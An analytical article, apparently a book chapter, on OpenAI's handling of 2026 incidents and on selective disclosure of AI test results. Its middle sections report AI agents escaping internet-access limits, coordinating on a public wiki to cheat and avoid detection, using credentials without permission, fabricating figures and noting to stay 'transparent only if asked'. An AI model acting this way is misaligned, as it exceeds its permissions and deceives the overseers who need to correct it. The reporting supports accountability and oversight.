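After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI shared parts of what it knew with four groups. Three invited researchers read the agents' logs, members of Congress got a letter, regulators asked for documents or received reports, and the public got a long technical report. Other OpenAI agents had used a German website as a message board for part of May and June. OpenAI left this out of the technical report and did not describe it in the letter to Congress, and the invited researchers' terms excluded it. The public learned of it on 4 September from people who had found the messages themselves.

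### Six days at OpenAI

The invited researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms in enough detail for readers to judge them.

On 29 July they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The question is fair because perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the test's tasks are impossible, and an impossible task pushes an agent towards cheating. But it was also the question most likely to shift some blame onto the test.

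OpenAI's conduct was out of scope. The researchers did not assess its safeguards, its investigation, its planned fixes or the extent of the break-in. They also did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern of incidents, although METR had earlier listed that as something such an investigation could cover. The agreed questions therefore did not cover the 27 June decision to let the test run, although that decision fell within the agreed dates.

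OpenAI set those dates at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The start date has an innocent explanation, because an agent gained full administrator access to the package server on 26 June. But the activity on the German wiki had stopped four days earlier, so it fell outside those dates.

OpenAI gave the researchers much better data over the course of their visits. For the first two, it supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample was useful for learning how agents attacked Hugging Face, but not for studying agents that read the message board and stayed out of the attack. The researchers pointed out gaps in two draft reports. On their last visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts selected with a simple search for the board's name.

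To check whether the larger set of transcripts was complete, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. The method resembles comparing Larkfield's server log with its review board's minutes, since an omission from one record shows up in the other. If the work had ended after two days, as OpenAI first planned, the researchers would have had about a fifth of the transcripts and no good way of knowing what was missing.

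OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except an outline of the terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. It also cut some context about how the main attacking model had been trained and used. In return, the report opens with a statement from the researchers on whether OpenAI removed anything important without letting them say so. They say it did not. This statement makes it harder for OpenAI to hide the removal of an important finding.

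Wijk and colleagues had too much to read in six days, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers found errors in it that they had missed for some time, and they expect that others remain. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They think a human with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes, but no human could have covered the material in six days.

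OpenAI paid no fee for this work, but it gave the researchers free credits for using its models, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. They used the credits to read OpenAI's own logs, so the credits threaten METR's independence less than its need to be invited back does.

### How independent was it?

The researchers raise that problem themselves in a footnote. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. Wijk and colleagues admit that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Few investigators would volunteer this, and it makes the rest of the report more believable, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

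David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, made the same point to Nolan: "Their access is entirely at OpenAI's discretion." He wanted dozens of people from organisations that were not cultivating a relationship with the company to have as much time and access as they needed. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the arrangement to a plane crash investigation in which somebody has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators get only days to read thousands of pages.

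Wildeford is right about the time but too harsh about the records. OpenAI handed over 1.2 million entries from the message board, and when the researchers complained about their transcripts, it found them better ones. It also invited them back twice, which a company determined to hide what its agents had done between 7 and 13 July would not have done.

The limits on scope are harder to defend. Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing the New York Times, complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The official window was longer, but almost all the data came from one week. The researchers reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI decided what they could study. An official air accident investigator doesn't depend on the airline's invitation, either for the current investigation or for future ones.

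### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for software developers that anybody can edit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the decade before AI agents added more than 15,000 over several weeks in May and June. The agents shared answers to their tasks, ways around OpenAI's restrictions and tips for avoiding detection. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names.

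Four researchers, including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, published the evidence on 4 September. Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd had found the wiki in late August while searching the open web for traces of stray agents, without access to OpenAI's systems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that they searched partly by asking GPT-5.6 Sol where it would look for message boards if it went rogue.

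About half of the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and much of the traffic came from Microsoft data centres that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own.

Thomas Larsen, one of the four researchers, describes a web search task in which the agents were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. The agents found that on this wiki a request to fetch a page could also change one. Ars Technica thought the agents were probably taking a hacking test. The responders of 27 June could explain the agents' probing that way, but a hacking test could not explain what the agents did on the wiki.

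Fortune (2026) reported that within days the same group, the Nightingale collective, had found more websites besides the wiki where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had posted messages and shared data.

### When did OpenAI know?

OpenAI has not said when it learned about the wiki. The best evidence is the site's visitor records, which show that people connected with OpenAI visited on 21 and 22 June. The agents' activity died out on 22 June. The researchers infer that staff found the wiki and shut the agents down, which is by far the most likely explanation. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, may give OpenAI too little credit, since something led its employees to an obscure German website.

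*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters story that accompanied the research, gives a later date. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it secret while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Late June is more than ten weeks before 4 September, so "weeks" is a loose description at best. The sources may have been vague, or some employees may have stopped the agents in June while more senior people heard about it only in July or August, as seems to have happened with the other message board.

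OpenAI knew about the wiki incident when it decided not to announce it. In its 5 September statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full, the company said it saw the wiki as a case of misalignment like others it had already made public. Forlini (2026) also reports that OpenAI confirmed it had known about the incident and had not reported it.

OpenAI gave Reuters a different reason for leaving the wiki out of the August report, saying the German activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face. That is true of the break-in itself but less convincing about the behaviour behind it, because in both cases OpenAI's agents got around limits on their internet access, built a message board and used it to cheat. Mowshowitz adds that the wiki explains where the agents in the July attack got their habit of starting messages with "zz". If he is right, the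 August report covered only the last part of the July message board's history.

Reuters also reported that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern that included the German incident. Four people said that others inside the company, including legal advisers, resisted. Nolan writes in Fortune that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. The Reuters story describes resistance to a wider investigation and secrecy by officials, but it does not mention pressure on individual employees to stay silent.

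OpenAI's denial is narrow: "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." It doesn't address the reported resistance from people outside the legal team or say who decided not to publish.

Four sources are more than most stories of this kind have, but they are anonymous and nobody has published a document. The lawyers had reasons to be careful. State attorneys general had told OpenAI in early August to preserve its records, and the law firm Steptoe points out that an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to demand the notes agents leave for each other. Meta's researchers described lawyers who worried about what a study might put on record. A similar worry at OpenAI would be unsurprising, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

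### A footnote for Congress

On 10 August, 29 members of the House of Representatives sent Sam Altman 23 numbered questions. The letter, from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, asked about more than Hugging Face. Three of the questions might have brought out the wiki:

- **Question 4** asked how many times the models involved, or others in their family, had reached the open internet from a test or training environment without authorisation. OpenAI could say that the wiki agents had permission to read the internet.
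- **Question 18** asked about other incidents "affecting other companies in similar ways". A dormant wiki for programmers is arguably not a company.
- **Question 13** asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary, whether in training, evaluation or internal use, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anybody.

The third is hard to avoid, because an agent that is only allowed to read websites has gone outside its boundary if it writes to one. OpenAI might argue that a model under test isn't "internally deployed", but the question explicitly lists training and evaluation.

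OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. The reply did not disclose the wiki, which is why Mowshowitz calls it a cover-up, but a footnote acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". Casar (2026) quotes those words in his answer of 2 September and complains that OpenAI "declines to describe or count them". He wrote that two days before the wiki became public, so hindsight can't have influenced his reading.

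The footnote could equally well describe the wiki, which the agents used from 24 May to 22 June, or the message board on OpenAI's own package server, which the company had already described in public. A member of Congress reading it on 31 August would have thought of the package server and had no reason to suspect a German website. The footnote is a good example of selective disclosure because it is accurate and OpenAI can cite it later, yet readers learned almost nothing from it. The footnote alone can't prove the intention that "cover-up" implies, but OpenAI had been asked a direct question and knew of an event that answered it.

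Casar also noted that OpenAI had not said whether it had shared information about the attack with law enforcement or any government agency, and had not addressed reports that somebody or something had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. OpenAI could leave questions unanswered at little legal risk because they came in a letter from individual members, not a subpoena. After the wiki story appeared, Representative Pat Ryan pointed out that he and Casar had asked OpenAI about similar cases and that it had refused to answer.

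Unlike the House members, Blumenthal asked in his letter of 9 September when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee heard about the breaches. He also asked whether the company had rejected any recommendations from this board committee, which can delay a release. If its members didn't know about the wiki either, OpenAI's own directors were about as uninformed as Congress.

### What regulators could ask for

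Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to Altman in early August and told OpenAI to keep everything "relating in any way to the July 2026 intrusion of Hugging Face" (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) then issued a subpoena that defined the intrusion as the events described in OpenAI's blog post and a report by Hugging Face, along with anything related to those events.

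OpenAI says the German activity "wasn't related to Hugging Face". On that view, the wiki falls outside both definitions, even though lawyers write such definitions broadly to prevent evasion. The attorneys general could only describe what they had heard of, mostly from OpenAI and Hugging Face, so incomplete public disclosure also narrowed what they thought to demand.

On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived before 31 August, OpenAI had told European officials what it left out of its letter to Congress, but if it arrived after 4 September, the incident was already in the news. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, publicly asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. Outsiders can't answer that question without knowing the date of the report.

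*Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that some members of the European Parliament called on the EU's AI Office to use its new powers instead of letting companies report on themselves.

### "Misalignment" or "security incident"

OpenAI's statement of 5 September gives the clearest explanation of why it handled the two events so differently. The company treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, and companies have long-established routines for contacting the victim, containing the damage and telling the public. It treated the wiki as misalignment, which it had regarded "largely as a research question". Researchers write up their findings in publications such as system cards (developers' reports on a model's tests and safeguards, usually published at release) and don't have to contact anyone directly.

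| | Hugging Face attack | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's label | Security incident | Misalignment |
| OpenAI staff knew by | 20 July | About 22 June, judging by their visits |
| Normal audience for such events | The victim, then the public | Readers of research publications |
| First public account of OpenAI's role | 21 July, from OpenAI | 4 September, from outside researchers |
| Delay | 1 day | 74 days |

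The label also affects legal duties. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents does not fit cleanly into either category.

OpenAI's choice has some merit. The Hugging Face agents took credentials and reached private data, while the wiki agents mostly cluttered a website that hardly anyone used. A security team that ran its full procedure every time an agent did something odd would soon be too busy to deal with real break-ins. OpenAI was also right that the industry had no agreed standard.

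But the label depended on the damage, which mattered less than how the agents had behaved. Agents with an ordinary search task had escaped their restrictions, organised themselves, and tried to carry on when a moderator began deleting their wiki pages. Outsiders needed to know this because even a harmless event can be good evidence about the next one.

The claim that this wasn't a security matter is disputed. The researchers found attempts to tamper with the site itself, and Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that these amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disagreed. As long as the developer alone settles such disagreements, it also decides who is told about the event.

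Stan says OpenAI habitually publishes categories of risk but withholds specific instances. In three earlier publications, OpenAI had written about agents using the internet in unintended ways. Someone who read all three carefully would have known that this happened, though not that thousands of messages were on a public website where anyone could have studied them.

### The disclosure process of 16 September

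OpenAI had promised a better system, and it published one eleven days later. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment. Safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

- **Ready for disclosure.** OpenAI publishes within six business days.
- **Minor investigation.** OpenAI publishes within 12 business days.
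- **Larger investigation.** This takes longer, and generally applies to complex cases that involve third parties.

OpenAI may issue a first notice before an investigation is complete, and security or legal obligations can delay the details. Employees who want a case disclosed and get overruled can take it to senior leadership.

*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes six reports that the company released along with the process, the earliest concerning behaviour from October 2025. In two of them, models left instructions for themselves to use later. One, an unreleased relative of GPT-6 Astra, wrote that it should "feel no obligation to be subservient". The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, told itself during training to be "transparent only if asked". In two more, models made things up. One used exposed credentials without permission to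 look for a California county's earnings figures, failed to find them, and invented them. Another uploaded a file to the web so that it would have something to cite. In the last two, agents passed each other information through channels they were not supposed to use, including the package server.

These reports are useful because they are specific, quote the models, and don't make OpenAI look good. They also broke a pattern of outsiders disclosing incidents first. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI identified the culprit, and independent researchers had published the wiki before OpenAI confirmed it. No outsider was about to reveal most of the six incidents in these reports.

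It is less clear that the process would have led OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. If an employee had flagged it on 22 June and the deadline ran from that day, OpenAI would have published by 30 June on the fastest track, before the package server went down on 4 July. On the second track, it would have published by about 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the wiki belonged to somebody else, so reviewers would probably have chosen the third track. That track has no fixed deadline, which means OpenAI may take longest to disclose the cases that affect outsiders most.

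Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. This is impossible to prove, but there is a good argument for it. The security leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know that agents were leaving messages for each other. A public report would have been hard for them to miss, and might have informed them when OpenAI's internal channels did not.

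The right of appeal also has a weakness, because appeals go to senior leadership and, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI officials kept the wiki quiet. An employee who wanted it published in August would have been appealing to people who may already have refused. An appeal to the Safety and Security Committee would at least reach someone outside management.

The process also depends on employees who are willing to flag problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that two weeks after announcing the process, OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team, and that on 31 October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers.

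### How many incidents?

The six reports are hard to interpret without the total number of incidents. Axios reported on 26 September that tens of thousands of incidents were under investigation, so the six look like a tiny and possibly flattering sample.

The comparison depends on what counts as one incident. OpenAI's report on the Astra relative covers 27 separate sets of notes, and its report on GPT-5.6 Sol covers behaviour that occurred "many" times. The wiki could be one incident, 3,700 if every named agent counts, or 18,000 if every message does. If the larger figure is a count of individual episodes, a few dozen well-chosen reports might describe most of them, but if it is a count of different kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI has reported very few of them.

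OpenAI could settle this by publishing a table each quarter showing how many cases employees or monitors flagged, how many were on each track, how many it decided not to disclose, and what it counts as one case. The table would answer most of Casar's Question 13 without revealing a trade secret or helping an attacker. The need for these numbers was plain by early September, when Blumenthal quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that from outside the attack felt like a big warning shot, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI's August post had also called the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

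### Anthropic's reply, and what outside testers published

Casar had sent Anthropic a similar letter about its own security lapses, and he was also dissatisfied with its answer. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) says that Anthropic released no logs and failed to fully answer most of the questions. In particular, it did not say how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, or whether the company had told anyone. OpenAI's response left the same gap, though it did include a footnote. This is Casar's description of Anthropic's letter, and he was pressing both companies for more, but it is easy to check whether a letter answers a question.

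Some of what outsiders know about Anthropic's models came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government organisation that Anthropic doesn't control. The institute published an incident report on its own cybersecurity tests. Steptoe's summary says that separate agents, most of them running Anthropic's Mythos 5, had turned a public page on the code-sharing site GitHub into a shared message board. OpenAI's agents did something very similar on the wiki.

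The institute also reported, on 4 August, that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had twice taken unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. OpenAI published its own account the same day. It added a case from Irregular, a security firm that tests OpenAI's models, in which a badly configured test environment had let models reach the internet. Nobody had to search the web for stray messages or wait 74 days for these disclosures. The institute had run the tests and kept its own logs, so it could publish whether or not OpenAI would have preferred to classify the incidents as research.

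## Why developers publish some test results and not others

Outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test some AI models, but developers run most tests of their own models and choose which results other people see. Some developers have been able to choose even on a public leaderboard, where outsiders judge the models.

### Meta's 27 private variants

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings much like those in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will beat the other.

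Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let some developers enter several unreleased variants of a model under code names, see the scores, and publish only that of the variant they preferred. They traced 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 launch in April 2025, and ten to Google. A separate leaderboard for image tasks had another 16 from Meta. They found no private variants from university laboratories.

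The team acknowledges that most of its members worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the same leaderboard. They never saw the scores of Meta's private variants, so their study can't establish how much Meta gained.

The public also could not download the model that had earned Meta's score. The site's operators said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a version customised "to optimize for human preference". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving to launch his own startup and was not inclined to protect Meta, but his account fits the operators' statement.

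### The best of 27

Suppose a developer's 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. The standard deviation measures the typical size of the chance error. If the errors follow a bell curve, each score has about a 97.4 percent chance of being less than 1.95 standard deviations above the true value. The probability that all 27 scores fall below that line is 0.974²⁷, or about 49 percent. So about half the time, the best score is at least 1.95 standard deviations too high. On average, it is about two standard deviations too high.

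Singh and colleagues measured the chance error by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, each with an uncertainty of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If those are the usual 95 percent ranges, the standard deviation is about 11 points. The operators' estimate, which assumes more votes per model, implies about five points.

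| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations | In points, if one is 11 | In points, if one is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

This calculation treats the errors as independent, which is reasonable on Arena because different visitors vote on each variant. But on a fixed test, closely related variants answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so their scores differ less by chance and picking the highest one inflates the result less. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants need the same correction as between five and 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are.

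Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed tests. The gap was large enough to rule out chance in only three pairs, even before allowing for private variants. The other 391 comparisons already showed very little, so hidden selection can hardly make them less informative.

### The operators' reply and the new rules

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It put the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

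They also criticized a simulation in which Singh and colleagues had found much larger gains. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out the operators' objections, argues that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality. This is a good objection, because a leaderboard is supposed to help a developer find its best model. The simulation's results are also inconsistent. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, although the best of 20 should score higher than the best of 10.

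The operators' answer about the two identical copies is weaker. They correctly pointed out that the scores were within each other's margin of error. But identical copies differ in score only by chance, so a developer that picks the higher score will tend to overstate the system's performance.

The operators' figure is probably closer to the truth for the effect of luck alone, which would mean that testing 27 variants adds about ten points. A model with a ten-point lead over another wins only about 51.4 percent of their contests. That difference is trivial to a user, but it can move a model up several places near the top of a crowded leaderboard.

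Developers may have another reason to enter many variants, since each one gives them visitors' prompts to train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent lifted its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

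The rules have since changed. From May 2025, if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena (2025) marked its model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) applies a similar mark to every model that its developer first tested anonymously. A developer that wants a score listed before release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ, which addresses the Llama 4 problem.

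New votes may not remove all the luck, though. Suppose a model's first 3,000 votes put it ten points too high. If Arena pools them with 2,000 unbiased new ones, the score is still about six points too high. Arena would have to discard the early votes to bring the expected error to zero, and the published rules don't require that.

Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants, perhaps at three at a time. Arena's newer rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, do neither. Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. For released models, Arena will not stop a test once it has begun, and it always publishes the scores. Applying the same rules to private variants would stop developers from keeping results private or withdrawing variants, but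 it might annoy customers, because Arena sells evaluations to AI laboratories and others (Arena's *FAQ*).

### Why silence should count as bad news

Sceptical readers might correct for selective publication by assuming that any test result a developer withholds is bad. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this idea, which economists call unravelling, in 1981.

Smith explains this with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose that grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and that at first only students with 3.8 or more tell employers their grades. Employers then assume that a silent student has the average of everyone below 3.8, which is 2.9. Students above 2.9 do better by disclosing their grades, so they do. The silent group now averages 2.45, so students above 2.45 disclose too. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0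 has nothing to gain from disclosing.

By the same reasoning, AI developers would publish every safety result without a law compelling them, but only if publishing cost nothing, nobody could fake a result, and the audience knew the result existed. Employers know that every student has grades, but readers of a system card usually don't know which tests the developer ran.

### Why silence works anyway

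In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting scholar Ronald Dye asked why managers withhold information whose release would affect only their company's share price. His answer, as Smith presents it, is that the audience can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news, so managers with bad news can stay silent without revealing that they have any.

An example with Larkfield shows how much developers can hide. Suppose a safety test's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 is the safest. Larkfield has run the test with probability *q*, and if it hasn't, it cannot prove that. Outsiders credit Larkfield with the result it publishes, or with their best estimate, *t*, if it publishes nothing.

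1. Larkfield publishes any result above *t* and withholds any result below it, since silence gets it a credit of *t*.
2. Larkfield may be silent because it ran no test. This has probability 1 − *q*, and the result would have averaged 1/2.
3. It may also be silent because it ran the test and got a result below *t*. This has probability *qt*, and such results average *t*/2.
4. The outsiders' best estimate weighs these two cases by their probabilities: *t* = [(1 − *q*)/2 + *qt*²/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qt*].
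5. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives *qt*² = (1 − *q*)(1 − 2*t*).
6. Adding (1 − *q*)*t*² to both sides gives *t*² = (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)².
7. Taking square roots and solving for *t* gives *t* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

| Probability *q* that Larkfield ran the test | Results below this are withheld (*t*) | Chance that a silent Larkfield has a result | Average published result |
|---|---|---|---|
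| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% | 0.55 |

As *q* approaches 1, *t* falls to zero and the unravelling argument holds again. But *t* falls slowly, so even when outsiders are 99 percent sure that the test took place, Larkfield can withhold the worst 9 percent of results.

The outsiders in this model judge correctly on average, because they allow for what Larkfield might be hiding. A reader who looks only at the published results would judge too favorably. At *q* = 0.5, the published results average 0.71, while the true average is 0.5.

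Selective disclosure matters to governments that want strong evidence before they regulate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists it among the biases in the evidence about AI. The paper's example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft worked on the faults but never published a report on their causes. A government can reasonably ask for good evidence before it passes a strict law, but if developers choose which evidence to publish, the government should first require them to publish more.

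Real companies disclose more than the model predicts. Smith notes that managers often announce bad news, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits over late disclosure. OpenAI published six incident reports in September 2026, which is hard to explain if a company cares only about looking good on the day of publication.

### When it pays not to test

Dye's model treats the probability that a developer has run a test as fixed, but developers choose whether to test. Suppose Larkfield's engineers suspect their model would score about 0.1, and outsiders think there is a 50 percent chance that Larkfield has run the test. If Larkfield runs the test and publishes the result, it gets a credit of 0.1. If it runs the test and hides the result, it gets 0.41, but it has paid for the test and has a damaging document on file that creates legal risk. If it never runs the test, it still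 gets 0.41 and avoids both the expense and the risk. If outsiders were 99 percent sure that Larkfield had tested, it would get only 0.09 by staying silent and would gain nothing by avoiding the test.

A developer with no idea how its model will do can run the test in private, publish a good result and hide a bad one. At *q* = 0.5, this gives it an average credit of 0.59, compared with 0.41 for not testing, so a free test is well worth running. But tests cost money and delay launches. If the expense and delay together are equivalent to losing 0.2 points of credit, the test isn't worth running at *q* = 0.5, where the gain is 0.17, but it is at *q* = 0.9, where the gain is 0.29.

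Habits of testing can therefore sustain themselves. Outsiders forgive a developer for publishing no results when testing is rare, so it has less reason to start. When testing is common, publishing nothing looks bad, and developers keep testing. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2009) considers whether costly testing leads sellers to test too little or too much. Both problems are plausible in AI, even for the same developer, which might skip an expensive safety test but run cheap tests of 27 model variants on a leaderboard based on user votes.

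Registering tests in advance gives developers less reason to withhold bad results. Medical researchers similarly list clinical trials on a public register before starting them. If Larkfield lists a test before running it, outsiders know that a result should exist. For that test *q* is close to 1, so Larkfield can no longer hide a bad result by letting outsiders assume it never ran the test.

The obvious weakness of voluntary registration is that Larkfield can decline. If outsiders assume it had an innocent reason, they will credit it with the average result of 0.5, which is better than the 0.41 it got before. The register therefore works best with a standard list of tests that outsiders expect every developer to run, because a missing test is then visibly a choice. Developers who expect good results have a reason to register, and the rest look increasingly suspicious, like the silent students.

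A register also helps with the best-of-27 problem if developers must list every variant, because readers who know that a score is the best of 27 can discount it. Yang and Chen's work shows that readers would also need some idea of how alike the variants were. At present, outsiders usually don't know either the number of variants or how alike they are.

### Silence in the release meeting

Dye's argument applies whenever one person might have a result and another can't tell whether they do. This includes an evaluation team and its own executives, at least if the team wants the launch to go ahead or fears the reaction to bad news.

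Suppose Larkfield's evaluators planned ten tests but bring only six results, all good, to the release meeting, saying they ran out of time for the other four. Executives will believe this, because evaluators often do run out of time. A busy executive may treat each missing result as average, or 0.5. But if the team had a 50 percent chance of running each missing test and withholds bad results as Dye's model predicts, the right estimate for each is 0.41. The results it obtained but withheld would average only 0.21.

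A missing result can easily have an innocent explanation. OpenAI had no sycophancy score for its GPT-4o update, for example, because its test was unfinished. An outsider who noticed the missing score could not have told whether OpenAI had a bad result or none.

Executives, unlike outsiders, can check the slides against the company's computing records and ask for any missing results. They should also ask why the team didn't run other tests, since a team that learns to fear bad results may stop looking for them.

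### What system cards leave out

Developers can test a model for dangerous capabilities before or after adding safeguards, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. Testing before shows what a criminal could get from the model if the safeguards failed, and testing after shows how well the safeguards hold. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared what developers had published about several models and found that most reported only one of the two results.

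OpenAI reported results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. But it released Deep Research, a tool based on its o3 model, with a "medium" risk rating and a promise to publish the system card later. Anthropic reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but none with safeguards in place. It did not clearly define "low-refusal". Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards.

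Developers that let anyone download their models disclosed even less. Meta said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1, but gave no details to support this. Alibaba published basic results for Qwen-2.5, tested with its safeguards on, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1. The missing results matter most for these models, because someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it to ignore its safeguards.

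All of these models are now old, so we can learn little from the comparison about current system cards. It still shows how misleading half of the evidence can be. Bowen and colleagues could not get versions of the models without safeguards, so they measured chemical knowledge with questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that somebody building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

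| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o looks the same as o1 on knowledge, but it complied with dangerous requests far more often. The o1 model complied about as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it would give much better-informed help to a criminal who got past its safeguards. By publishing only one of these measures, a developer could make either o1 or GPT-4o look safer than it was without giving a false number.

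Readers can't tell from such a gap whether the developer ran the missing test. Meta, however, said it had tested Llama 3.1 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the unravelling argument applies more strongly to Meta than to DeepSeek. When a company says it has results but publishes only a reassuring sentence about them, readers have some reason to suspect that the results are less reassuring than the sentence.

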